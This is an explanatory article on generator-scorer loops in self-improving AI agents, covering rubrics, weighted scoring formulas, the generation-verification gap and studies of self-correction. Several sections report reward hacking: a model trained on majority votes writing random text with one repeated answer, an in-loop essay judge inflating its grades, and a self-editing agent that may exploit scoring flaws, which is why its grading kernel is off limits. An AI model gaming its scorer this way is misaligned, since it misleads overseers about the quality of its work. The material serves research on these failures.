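# Planner-scorer architectures in self-improving agents: generating candidates and scoring them against a rubric

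## What a generator, a scorer and a rubric do in an improvement loop

In a planner-scorer architecture, one part of an AI system, the generator, produces candidates, and another part, the scorer, grades them against a rubric. A candidate can be an essay, a mathematical proof, a program, or a new set of instructions for another system. The rubric is an explicit list of criteria, usually weighted. The system can then use the score to pick one candidate over the others, send a draft back for revision, train a model, or decide whether to keep a change to its own code.

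The generator and the scorer are usually large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots, though a scorer can also be an ordinary program that runs tests. A scorer that is a language model is called a judge, and a generator in training is called a policy. Papers also call the scorer an evaluator, verifier, critic, grader or reviewer, with no consistent difference in meaning. Many of these systems are agents, each made up of a language model and the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions and lets it act. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls that software the harness, while *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls it the scaffold.

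"Planner" has two meanings in this literature. Sometimes the planner is the generator. In *GRASP* (2026), planning modules write several candidate plans for a task, a separate language model rates each one from 0 to 100, and the system uses the highest-rated plan. In other systems, the planner comes before the loop and writes instructions for another part to follow, so its plan is not one of the candidates being scored. The planner in *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026) must settle every decision in a numbered list of steps for an executor, and its prompt forbids it to do the task itself. In a software-building system from the AI company Anthropic, the planner turns a request of one to four sentences into a full product specification.

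Improvement loops separate generating from scoring because judging an output is often easier than producing one. When it is, filtering the generator's candidates through the scorer raises their average quality, and the size of that rise is called the generation-verification gap. Otherwise, the loop mostly wastes computing time. Bias is another reason to separate the roles. Judges tend to overrate their own outputs and those of similar models, which researchers call self-preference, so a second copy of the generator is not a neutral scorer.

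Pairing a generator with a scorer is an older idea than language models. In actor-critic learning, which Andrew Barto, Richard Sutton and Charles Anderson described in 1983, an actor chooses actions and learns from a critic's estimate of how well things are going. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced generative adversarial networks in 2014. In these, as Zhou and colleagues explain, a generator that imitates real data and a discriminator that tries to spot the imitations train against each other. Neither design had a written standard. Constitutional AI, which Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2022, added one in the form of a list of principles. The model criticises and revises its own answers against the list, and AI judgements based on the same principles are then used for further training. Rubrics are similar to such constitutions, and *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement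 Learning for Language Models* (2026) puts both into one mathematical framework. *Don't Generate, Discriminate* (2022) had an agent list candidate plans for a language model to score. Two years later, Anthropic's *Evaluator optimizer* (2024) presented the write-and-grade loop as a standard method for tasks that have clear criteria and where feedback demonstrably improves the answer.

### One round, step by step

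A round is one pass through the loop. For a single piece of work, the whole procedure fits in a few lines of pseudocode:

```
best, best_score, comments = nothing, 0, nothing
repeat at most max_rounds times:
    candidate = generator(task, best, comments)     # propose or revise
    score, comments = scorer(candidate, rubric)     # score
    if best is nothing or score > best_score:
        best, best_score = candidate, score         # keep
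    if best_score >= pass_mark:
        stop
return best
```

From the second round on, the generator works from the best version so far and the scorer's latest comments. A candidate that scores no higher than the current best is discarded, but the generator still receives the comments on it, so the next attempt can avoid the same fault. The number of rounds is capped because some work will never satisfy the rubric.

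Commercial versions follow much the same rules. Anthropic's *Define outcomes* documents one such product, in which the developer must supply a rubric. The platform starts a grader with its own context window (the text a model works from when it answers) so that the writer's choices don't influence the grade. A verdict of "satisfied" ends the loop, and "needs revision" sends an explanation back to the writer. The loop also ends when it reaches its iteration limit, which is three by default and twenty at most, so it can return work that never passed.

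Nowicki and Bhat (2026), in *Outcomes*, describe this product working on a one-page brief about the economics of public fast charging for electric cars. The task named seven topics. The rubric defined what counted as covering each one and required the grader to open every cited web page and search it for the quoted words. The first draft covered five topics properly, but it described demand charges (the fees a utility levies on peak power draw) without giving a figure, and it took the net loss of EVgo, a charging company, from a news article when the rubric required the company's own annual or quarterly report. The writer then added a demand charge figure of $20 per kilowatt and found a document on the US securities regulator's website to support the net loss. The grader rejected that document because it was a press release that EVgo had filed with the regulator. On the third pass the writer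 cited the annual report, and the brief passed just under 13 minutes after the start.

This is a single run in a vendor's tutorial, and Nowicki and Bhat warn that other runs will likely differ. It illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how often the loop helps. Still, both rejections were based on distinctions that appeared in the rubric but not in the task. Without the rubric's line about press releases, the loop would have ended a round earlier with a weaker source in the brief.

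### What the score can change

The most limited use of a score is to choose among finished candidates, as *GRASP* does with its plans. This changes nothing for the next task. A score with comments can also shape the next draft, as in the charging brief, but the quality of the comments is then the weak point. *Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning* (2026) points out that keeping a critique does not establish that the error it describes is real.

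Choosing and revising candidates improves the output but doesn't change the system. Ren and colleagues describe an agent as a model's parameters plus the scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and control logic around the model, and they reserve "self-improvement" for lasting changes to either part. Working notes and half-finished plans belong to neither, since the agent typically discards them when the task ends.

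An improvement loop can make lasting changes to the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts. In reinforcement learning, the score serves as a reward. The model answers many prompts, the scorer grades the answers, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. The loop can also make lasting changes to a prompt. Zhou and colleagues cite GEPA, in which a language model reads records of earlier runs, proposes new instructions, and keeps them only after a test. A loop can also change the agent's own program. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, another of their examples, a coding agent edits its own code, and evaluation determines whether the new version enters an archive from which later versions descend. Ren and colleagues consider changes to the scaffold faster and easier to reverse than changes to weights, which take more computing but affect everything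 the model does.

A scoring error does more harm when it changes the system's weights or code than when it affects only the selection of one answer, because the change carries over into every later task.

A keep-or-discard rule can also be too strict. Zhou and colleagues imagine an agent whose web searches keep failing. It first edits its logging code to record the requests it sends, which lets it see and repair a faulty date format in the next round. The logging edit doesn't raise the score by itself, so a rule that keeps only edits with an immediate gain, like the one they describe in a system called Ecdysis, would discard it, and the agent would never make the repair. At the other extreme, some systems they review store new memories or instructions without any acceptance test.

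### The rubric as a contract

Rubrics come from education, where students and markers use them to see what earns a grade. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) distinguishes holistic rubrics, which give one overall grade, from analytic rubrics, which score each criterion separately. Analytic scoring reduces the risk that a good impression on one criterion affects the scores on others. It also gives the generator a list of failed criteria, which it can act on more easily than a low overall score.

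A rubric defines in advance what the generator and scorer will count as done. In Anthropic's software-building system, the two agents negotiate this definition for each chunk of work before any code is written. Vague criteria make grades noisy, so Anthropic's documentation recommends a criterion like "The CSV contains a price column with numeric values" over "The data looks good". The rubric also sets pass thresholds and weights, which determine how much strength on one criterion can offset weakness on another. A threshold on the total score lets strong results on some criteria make up for failure on others, while a threshold on a single criterion has to be met regardless of the other scores.

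The contract also has to specify what evidence counts, and careless rubrics usually fail here. According to Nowicki and Bhat, the default failure is a grader that approves everything. A grader asked to check that a brief covers demand charges can skim the page, find a paragraph on the subject and pass it, but if it must also find the figure in that paragraph, it has to look. *Trace2Eval* (2026), a method for evaluating coding agents, specifies the evidence required for every dimension of its rubric. Other tools collect that evidence by examining and running the code before a judge awards 0, 1 or 2.

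Finally, someone has to control changes to the rubric, because a generator that could rewrite its own rubric could easily get a perfect score. *Constraint-Aware Test-Time Scoring for LLM and VLM Candidate Selection* (2026) guards against a milder form of this problem. One model drafts candidates, and another uses only the task description to choose which optional checks to apply and how to weight them. The second model isn't shown the candidates, so it can't tailor the checks to favour one of them. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent that edits itself. The agent may change its own prompts and procedures, at most twelve files at a time, but not the kernel, the program that grades the result. The kernel keeps an edit only if scores on two separate sets of tasks fall by no more than 0.03 and costs rise to no more than one and a half times the old level. A human must review any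 gain larger than 0.3, which seems wise, since a gain that large may mean the agent has found a flaw in the scoring.

### A weighted score, worked through

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turn a rubric into a single number with this formula:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here w is a criterion's weight, and g is 1 if the scorer finds the criterion's property in the answer and 0 if not. Weights are positive for properties the answer should have and negative for those it should avoid. The result is always between 0 and 1.

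In a hypothetical example, a scorer uses a rubric to grade two answers to a question about a medicine. Answer A is sound except that it omits the warning sign that should send a patient to a doctor. Answer B includes everything the rubric requires but also makes a false claim.

| Criterion | Weight | g for A | g for B | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct dose | +5 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
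| Names the warning sign | +3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Is readable | +1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Makes a false claim | −4 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Total out of 13 | | | | 10 (0.77) | 9 (0.69) |

A wins under the full rubric. If we delete the last criterion, the maximum falls to 9 and B wins with both answers unchanged, scoring 9/9 (1.00) to A's 6/9 (0.67).

The size of the penalty also matters. A leads only if B's false claim loses more points than A's missing warning sign. At a weight of −3 the two answers tie, and at −2 B wins. Whoever sets the weights decides, perhaps without noticing, how many omissions are as bad as one false claim.

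The choice of formula also affects the scores. An empty answer contains no false claim, so it gets 4 points out of 13, or 0.31, under the formula of Mahmoud and colleagues. Rao and Callison-Burch instead subtract penalties from the positive points, divide by the positive weights alone and set negative results to 0. Their method gives the empty answer 0, A 6/9 (0.67) and B 5/9 (0.56). For a single rubric, the two formulas rank answers the same way, except that the second ties all answers whose penalties outweigh their credits. They can still disagree about which answers meet a fixed pass mark. At 0.70, A passes under the first formula and fails under the second.

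### Reward hacking and Goodhart's law

The loop optimizes a proxy score, which stands in for the quality people want. Reward hacking occurs when the proxy score rises while the intended quality stays the same or falls, and it requires no intent on the machine's part. If the medical rubric lacked its fourth criterion, a generator that padded its answers with confident fabrications would lose no points for them, and would gain points whenever a fabrication happened to satisfy one of the other three. Repeated selection or training would then favour the padding.

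Rubrics are attractive mainly because they make standards explicit, as *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) acknowledges, but a rubric that misses an important requirement can still give a misleading reward, even if its feedback is fluent. Economists know the general problem as Goodhart's law, popularly stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It is named after Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities in monetary policy tend to break down once a government tries to use them for control.

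Mahmoud and colleagues, who measured reward hacking in medicine and science, trace it to two sources. The scorer may misapply a sound criterion, for instance by crediting a warning sign that the answer only hints at. Or the scorer may apply every criterion correctly, but the rubric leaves something out, as with the deleted penalty. A better scorer would misapply fewer criteria, but it would still give answer B a perfect score under the shortened rubric, because all three remaining verdicts are correct.

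Detecting either fault requires a measurement from outside the loop. A reference score is a stronger or independent measure of quality that the loop does not optimize. A hidden grade comes from data or tests that the generator never sees. A ground-truth anchor is a fixed set of examples with known answers, used to check the scorer. *Trace2Eval*, for example, compares its judge's scores with scores that human graders agreed on, and uses the disagreements to refine the judge's instructions. Any of these measures can also be wrong, but a loop that never optimizes against them has no chance to learn to exploit their errors.

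## When scoring a model's own answers makes them better: a controlled study

Researchers can measure how much a scorer contributes to a loop by using problems with known answers. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had language models solve mathematics problems and grade their own solutions, then used the known answers to check whether filtering by grade raised the share of correct solutions. The study, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, also formally defined the generation-verification gap. Its definitions remain more useful than its numerical results, because newer models have long since surpassed the 2023 and 2024 models it tested.

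### Calculating the gap

Let f be the generator, g the scorer, and J(f) the average true quality of f's answers over a set of tasks. The gap is

$$\mathrm{gap}(f,g) = J\big(f[w(\hat u_g)]\big) - J(f)$$

Here û is the score that g gives an answer, and w converts that score into a weight, so the first term is the quality of f's answers after reweighting. In most of the experiments, w is a cut-off that gives full weight to answers that reach the pass mark and none to the rest. The formula then compares the accuracy of the accepted answers with the accuracy of all the answers.

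Suppose a generator is right 40% of the time, and its scorer accepts 80% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the scorer accepts 32 of the 40 right ones and 18 of the 60 wrong ones. Of the 50 accepted answers, 64% are right, which is 24 percentage points higher than the generator's accuracy without the scorer.

A generator that is already right 99% of the time can gain only one point, however good its scorer. Song and colleagues therefore also define a relative gap, which divides the gain by the room for improvement:

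$$\mathrm{gap}_{\mathrm{rel}}(f,g) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{J_x(f[w(\hat u_g)]) - J_x(f)}{U_{\max} - J_x(f)}\right]$$

The subscript x marks the average quality on a single prompt, and U is the highest quality possible. If every prompt behaves like the example, the relative gap is 24/60, or 0.40. The division happens for each prompt before averaging, and this order can change the result a good deal. If filtering lifts one prompt from 90% to 100% and leaves another at 10%, the average gap is 5 points and the relative gap is 0.5. Dividing the averages instead would give 0.1.

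Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) call the same calculation "verifier gain" in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* and warn against choosing a scorer by how often its verdicts are correct. The scorer in the example gives the correct verdict 74% of the time and adds 24 points. If a generator were right 90% of the time, a scorer that accepted all its answers would also be correct 90% of the time but add nothing.

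### From better answers to a better model

To improve the generator itself, the loop has to train it on the accepted answers, and Song and colleagues name three conditions for this to work. The candidates must vary in quality, since a generator that always gives the same answer leaves nothing to select. The scorer must be informative enough to produce a positive gap. And the training must be faithful, so that the new model performs about as well as the filtered answers it learned from. If it differs from them by at most ε, then

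$$J(f_{t+1}) - J(f_t) \ge \mathrm{gap}(f_t, g) - \varepsilon$$

where t numbers the rounds. With an ε of 4 points, one round takes the generator in the example from 40% to at least 60%.

The effect of a second round depends on whether the scorer's mistakes are random or systematic. Assuming perfect training, the generator starts this round at 64%. If the mistakes are random, the scorer again accepts 80% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, so 83% of the accepted answers are right. But if the 18 wrong answers passed the first round because the scorer always accepts answers of that kind, the generator has been trained to produce more of them, and the scorer can't remove any. If the scorer also always accepts the kinds of right answers it accepted before, everything passes and the second round gains nothing. If it still rejects a fifth of the right answers at random, accuracy falls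 to 59%.

### Results in mathematics

The experiments covered seven series of open models, from half a billion to 72 billion parameters. Each model wrote 128 solutions to every problem and graded each solution once. The problems came from GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems, and MATH, which contains competition problems. Song and colleagues used base models, which have had only their initial training on text, because the later training that turns a model into a chatbot may already include some self-improvement.

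They also tried several ways of grading. In multiple-choice scoring, the score is the probability that the model assigns to the word "Correct" rather than "Incorrect". In chain-of-thought scoring, the model first writes a short justification and then gives a mark from 1 to 10 or a plain verdict. In a tournament, the model compares solutions in pairs, and the winner of each pair advances. The table shows the gap in percentage points on GSM8K for six of the models.

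| Model and size in parameters | Accuracy before filtering (%) | Multiple choice, 80th-percentile cut-off | Mark of at least 8 out of 10 | Five-round tournament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5, 0.5 billion | 11.3 | −1.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Qwen-2, 0.5 billion | 26.2 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Llama-2, 7 billion | 11.6 | 2.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Qwen-1.5, 7 billion | 53.2 | 7.4 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Qwen-1.5, 14 billion | 63.9 | −5.6 | 1.7 | 3.2 |
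| Qwen-1.5, 72 billion | 74.6 | 4.8 | 2.5 | 6.4 |

Song and colleagues conclude that small models can't improve themselves, citing the first three models in the table as examples. The results for the smallest Qwen-1.5 support this. The other two gain almost nothing when they have to reason about the grade, but they gain 2 to 3 points under multiple-choice scoring, so the conclusion is a little too strong. Most of the larger models' gains are also modest, between 1 and 8 points.

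The 14-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 had the oddest results. Filtering its solutions by its own grades made them 5.6 points worse or 1.7 points better, depending on how the researchers asked for the grade. Chain-of-thought scoring was steadier and gave a positive gap for every medium-sized and large model.

The absolute gap shows no clear trend with model size, but the relative gap grows with size under at least some scoring methods. When answers are scored out of 10, the relative gap rises from about zero for the smallest Qwen-1.5 model to 0.15 for the largest, with a dip at 7 billion parameters. Song and colleagues conjecture that it grows in proportion to the logarithm of the computing power used in pre-training. They found no such pattern in the chatbot versions of two Qwen series, and they describe their analysis as preliminary.

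### Puzzles and facts

Solving a large Sudoku puzzle takes enormous computation, but checking a finished grid takes very little. Song and colleagues tested the models on 288 small four-by-four puzzles. The largest Qwen-2 model solved 8.8% of them, and filtering its answers by its own grades raised this to 25.8%. For the three smaller Qwen-2 models, filtering changed accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points.

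A check that is easy in theory doesn't help a scorer that can't carry it out. To check a Sudoku grid, a model has to go through the rows, columns and blocks without losing its place, and its training text probably contained many worked checks of arithmetic but few of Sudoku. This explanation is a guess the researchers made after seeing the results, but it fits the pattern.

Filtering helps less with factual questions, because there is often nothing to work out. A model that doesn't know who wrote a novel has no obvious way to check a name it has just proposed. On 3,610 trivia questions from the Natural Questions dataset, the largest Qwen-2 model was right 41% of the time and gained 0.3 points from filtering. Song and colleagues used only multiple-choice scoring here, which had also given poor results on mathematics, so the method may partly explain the small gain. However, Lu and colleagues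 also found larger gains in mathematics and logic puzzles than in tests of knowledge, across nine benchmarks.

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) does find a gap for facts, though it measures the gap differently. The researchers invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a fictitious disease, and trained eight open models on paraphrases of them. During training, they tested whether each model could state a fact and whether it could tell the true version from a plausible false one. The models learned to recognise the facts before they could state them. Further training on unrelated facts damaged recall more than recognition. When the researchers changed the answer to a question and trained the models on the new one, the models stated the new answer but still accepted the old one too. A scorer with out-of-date knowledge can therefore pass two contradictory answers.

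Davidson and colleagues also tested commercial models on real events. OpenAI's GPT 5.4 was right 50% of the time when asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013. It accepted 80% of true scores and rejected 88% of false ones. Using the same arithmetic as the worked example, filtering would leave answers that were 87% right, a gap of 37 points.

That figure depends on the model rejecting its own wrong answers as easily as the false scores the researchers supplied, which it probably can't do. In a test on weekly music charts, models were worse at rejecting a song that had held the same position a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten. If a model's own mistakes are usually near misses like these, it could be good at recognition in general and still gain little from grading itself. This would reconcile the two studies, but Davidson and colleagues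 did not test whether models can improve by selecting among their own answers.

### Repeated rounds

Song and colleagues put four Qwen-1.5 models, from 7 to 72 billion parameters, through several rounds of grading and retraining on GSM8K. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for all four. When they used multiple-choice scoring on the smallest model, the gap was almost gone after one round.

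In the first round, the two smaller models improved by more than the gap could explain. The extra improvement came from the answer format, because the test counted only answers that ended with a set phrase, and retraining made the models use that phrase more reliably. Someone who compared only accuracy before and after retraining would have mistaken this for better mathematics.

The retrained models also produced a narrower range of answers. The researchers measured this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. Over the rounds, pass@k rose when k was small and fell when k was large. A single attempt was more likely to succeed, but the model could no longer solve some problems that it had once solved on a rare attempt.

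To find the cause, Song and colleagues repeated the training of the 7-billion-parameter model with two fixed scorers. The loss of range disappeared when they filtered with the true answers but remained when the 72-billion-parameter model graded, because the larger model accepted wrong answers on some problems and the smaller model converged on them. Further progress needs new information, which a loop can get by replacing a scorer that can no longer distinguish between candidates, as the Red Queen Gödel Machine does.

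Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe this levelling-off with a pair of equations:

$$\frac{dU_s}{dt} = -\alpha E, \qquad \frac{dU_v}{dt} = -\beta E, \qquad E \approx k\,(U_s - U_v) - b$$

U measures the model's uncertainty, which is higher when the model assigns lower probability to its own answers, so lower values are better. The subscript s stands for the solver, the model's ordinary answers, and v for the verifier, the answers it selects after grading several attempts. Training makes the ordinary answers more like the selected ones. The training effect E is stronger when the difference in uncertainty between the two is larger, and α and β set how fast U_s and U_v respond to it. α is assumed to be larger than β, so the ordinary answers improve faster than the selected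 ones. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the difference shrinks exponentially.

If b is zero, the starting difference limits the total improvement in the ordinary answers, which equals that difference multiplied by α/(α−β). If the selected answers never improved, β would be zero, and the ordinary answers would catch up and then stop improving. If the selected answers improved half as fast as the ordinary ones, the total improvement would be twice the starting difference.

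Over ten passes of training, Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, improved from 30% to 45% on the MATH problems it trained on, and exponential curves closely fitted its uncertainty. The close fit provides only limited support, because many processes that level off look exponential over ten points, and the equations describe the curve without explaining why a model would follow it. The equations also describe uncertainty rather than correctness, and a model can be very sure of a wrong answer.

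### Training on a majority vote

A self-improvement loop can reward agreement among a model's answers instead of using a judge. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, write 32 solutions to each problem. They treated the most common final answer as correct, giving a reward of 1 to every solution that matched it and 0 to the others. They then trained the model on these rewards with reinforcement learning, without using the true answers.

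The method relies on right answers agreeing with each other more often than wrong ones do. If 13 of 32 solutions reach the right answer and the other 19 are scattered, the right answer wins the vote. But if 15 of those 19 reach the same wrong answer, that answer wins, and training makes it more common.

At first the results were surprisingly good. The researchers trained the model on three sets of problems and tested it on competition problems outside those sets. At its best, the model was about twice as accurate as before training. For two of the three training sets, it matched a version that had learned from the true answers.

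On DAPO, the third and hardest set, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps, then collapsed as the reward jumped. The model had begun to write essentially random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every problem. This was reward hacking, since 32 identical answers always agree and so earn the maximum reward. The model trained on MATH collapsed in the same way after more than two passes through the data.

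Shafayat and colleagues tested three remedies. The true answers to 1% of the DAPO problems, about 170, were enough to show when to stop training. Taking the majority votes once, from the original model, and keeping them fixed made training much more stable and gave similar accuracy, presumably because the model could no longer change the answer key by changing its answers. Keeping the votes fixed doesn't correct those that were wrong, however. Training on only the easiest third of the problems kept accuracy from collapsing through three passes, even when the researchers chose those problems by the size of the majority rather than by the true answers.

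Voting had a different result when the researchers trained the model on the 30 problems of a single competition. The model's solutions to each problem soon all gave the same answer, and accuracy levelled off without collapsing. When all 32 solutions earn the same reward, training no longer favors any of them over the others. The first of the three conditions then fails because the candidates no longer vary. All these results come from one base model and may not carry over to others.

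### When a second model helps

Song and colleagues also had one model grade another, using the Llama-2 and Qwen-2 families. Changing one model at a time, they found that a stronger scorer widened the gap, while a stronger generator narrowed it because its remaining errors were harder to detect. Using a small model to grade a larger one did not reliably help.

Besides model strength, the gains from grading depend on how closely the solver and grader are related. Lu and colleagues compared 37 open models in both roles and found the smallest gains when a model graded itself. Gains were somewhat larger when it graded another model from the same family, and larger still when it graded one from a different family. Graders also accepted more wrong answers when the two models' solutions were more similar in wording and content, which is related to the bias that arises when a model judges its own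 answers.

The strongest models in that study, from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families, gained almost nothing from grading themselves. This seems to contradict the earlier finding that the relative gap grows with computing power. Lu and colleagues point out that the older models in the study, such as Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, did benefit. The newer families have had extra training in step-by-step reasoning, and they often check their work as they write. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, against 1 to 2% for the older families. A separate grading step would then repeat a check already made. Phrase counts can't prove that this repetition explains the result, and the same models also accepted more of their own wrong answers, which might explain it equally well.

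Training a small model on answers from a larger one can even lower its accuracy. Sun and colleagues replaced some of a small model's self-selected training answers with answers from DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. For Phi-4-mini on MATH, this raised accuracy by about one point. For Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K, the replacement made the starting selection 1.6 points less accurate than the small model's own, and final accuracy was 0.8 points lower.

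A second model isn't always necessary either. Song and colleagues had the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen-2 grade its own solutions by two methods. Multiple-choice scoring gave a gap of 5.3 points, and marks out of 10 gave 2.8. Keeping only the solutions that passed both gave 7.7, because the two methods made different mistakes and each removed wrong answers that the other had let through. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5, multiple-choice grading did harm, and adding the other methods barely helped, leaving the gap at −5.6.

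The formula for the gap does not include the number of agents. A separate scorer helps by rejecting wrong answers that the generator would have accepted, and a second copy of the same model given the scorer role may reject very few of them. Developers can easily test this before building a loop by having the scorer grade a sample of the generator's answers once, against a known key, and counting how many right and wrong answers pass. Lu and colleagues compared that estimate with actual filtering for 144 pairs of models, allowing up to ten attempts per problem, and found that it predicted the real gains well.

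## One model as both writer and judge: the essay-editing experiment

The simplest improvement loop uses one model as both writer and judge. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) builds such a loop from three prompts, with which the model writes an output, gives feedback on it, and revises it. Worked examples in the prompts show the model how to point to a specific fault and propose a fix. Each revision prompt includes the earlier drafts and comments, and the loop ends after at most four revisions.

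The researchers tried this on seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, all OpenAI models, and reported an average gain of about 20 percentage points. GPT-4's refined conversational replies beat its first drafts in about 75% of comparisons. For tasks like this, which had no automatic measure, people compared the outputs blind and GPT-4 also rated them, so some of the evidence comes from GPT-4 judging its own outputs.

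Mathematics was the exception, with gains of at most 0.2 points. ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the solutions said that everything looked good. The gain passed 5 points only when an outside source identified the wrong answers. Madaan and colleagues also examined 35 failed refinements in mathematics and code by hand and attributed 94% of them to faulty feedback and 6% to faulty revision.

### Reasoning without outside feedback

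Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, review the answer and answer again, and found that this often made them less accurate. After two rounds, GPT-4's accuracy on the grade-school problems of GSM8K fell from 95.5% to 89.0%, and Llama-2's fell from 62.0% to 36.5%. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, GPT-3.5 dropped from 75.8% to 41.8% because it often replaced right answers with plausible wrong ones.

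Some earlier papers had reported large gains on the same tests. Huang and colleagues traced these gains to the stopping rule, which used the answer key to end the loop as soon as an answer was right. The model could therefore never replace a right answer with a wrong one, so revision could only help. GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 75.9% to 84.3% with the answer key but fell to 74.7% without it.

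Huang and colleagues also found a flaw in one of the Self-Refine tasks, which asks for a text that uses 20 to 30 given words. The first prompt didn't clearly require all of the words, but the feedback step checked for missing ones. In the original experiment, refinement raised coverage from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement into the first prompt, the first draft covered 82%, and refinement lowered this to 75%. The original gain came from giving the writer an instruction that it should have had from the start. The same error could exaggerate the benefit of any rubric-guided loop whose writer sees the rubric only through the judge's feedback.

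These results concern reasoning in models from 2023. Huang and colleagues allow that models may judge style or safety better than they judge their own logic.

### What newer models can do

Reasoning models, such as the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families, often check their work as they write, and a further review adds little on difficult open-ended tasks. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no items, and an answer passes only if GPT-4.1 marks every item yes. Over five unaided turns, the models' pass rates changed by between −2.5 and +2.6 points. GPT-5's rose from 27.5% to 29.1%.

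When the researchers told the models which checklist items they had failed, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 went from 18.7% to 98.4%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 75.8% when given the whole checklist but not told which items it had passed or failed, compared with 31.3% when given nothing. The models could evidently fix their answers once they knew what an answer had to contain, though I would discount the size of these gains.

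The researchers derived most of the checklists from reference answers, so an item can give away part of the solution. GPT-4.1 both chose which items to send back and awarded the final pass.

Self-revision has clearer benefits on tasks that are easy to check. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models on logic puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to verify. One unaided revision raised Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's score from 61% to 83%, and no model changed more than 2.1% of all answers from right to wrong. On two broader reasoning tests, that figure reached 13%, though most models still improved overall. Claude Haiku 4.5 got worse at Codenames, a word-association game, where it replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns. Stav and colleagues compared each revision only with the first answer, and they didn't test long-form writing.

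Developers can also train models to revise. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) cites SCoRe, which uses reinforcement learning to teach correction over several turns. However, *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) links longer self-correction to lower accuracy in small models, including reasoning models.

### The essay task

Essays have no answer key, so a judge can drift away from human opinion unnoticed. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) tested for this drift using 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. One copy of a model, the judge, graded each essay and suggested improvements, and another copy, the author, rewrote it. After five rounds, each essay had six versions, including the original.

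Both copies received the same rubric, which covered conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, details and style. The judge marked each item from 1 to 10 and then gave an overall mark on the same scale. Two marked sample essays illustrated good and poor work. The two copies had different instructions, and neither was told that the other was a language model. Pan and colleagues ran the experiment once with GPT-3.5 in both roles and once with GPT-4.

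The reference score came from 23 freelancers hired through Upwork. All were native English speakers who had a humanities background or taught the humanities, and all first completed a trial round on essays of known quality. Three of them graded each version using the same rubric as the judge. Nobody saw two versions of the same essay, so no one could reward a text for having improved.

For another comparison, a third copy of the model graded each version without seeing the earlier drafts or comments. Its marks had no effect on the rewriting. This copy was called the offline judge, and the judge inside the loop was called the online judge.

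### How the scores diverged

With GPT-3.5, the online judge and the human raters gave the original essays roughly similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the human scores and stayed high, while the human scores fell in the last round. By Pan and colleagues' definition, this is reward hacking, because the scores diverged even though the judge and the raters followed the same rubric. The model was not trained during the experiment, so the effect came entirely from text passed between two copies of it.

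The judge was less reliable on some rubric items than on others. For conventions, its marks and the human marks rose together through all the rounds. For depth, details and style, human raters saw improvement for one round at most, and then their marks levelled off or fell. Grammar has fairly definite rules, but a judge can mistake ornament for depth or style. An overall mark hides this difference, which is a good reason to compare a judge's marks with human marks on each criterion.

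Pan and colleagues also varied how many earlier rounds of the conversation they gave each copy of the model. The writer and the judge each got either one or three, which made four combinations. The judge's scores diverged from the human scores when both copies got the same number of rounds, and diverged more with three rounds than with one. When the copies got different numbers of rounds, the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores was no longer statistically significant.

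Pan and colleagues propose that a shared history leads both copies to misread the rubric in the same way, so the author makes a change that the judge scores too highly. A simpler explanation is that the judge raises its scores because it can see the author following its advice. But this can't easily account for the whole pattern, because the judge also saw earlier drafts in the two mixed settings, where the gap was not significant. Each setting had only 23 starting essays, so a real gap could have gone undetected. Pan and colleagues call some of the trends counterintuitive.

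The offline judge's marks are firmer evidence that context matters. This judge was a fresh copy of the same GPT-3.5, given the same rubric but not the conversation, and its marks stayed close to the human ones. The inflation in the online judge's marks therefore depended on the conversation.

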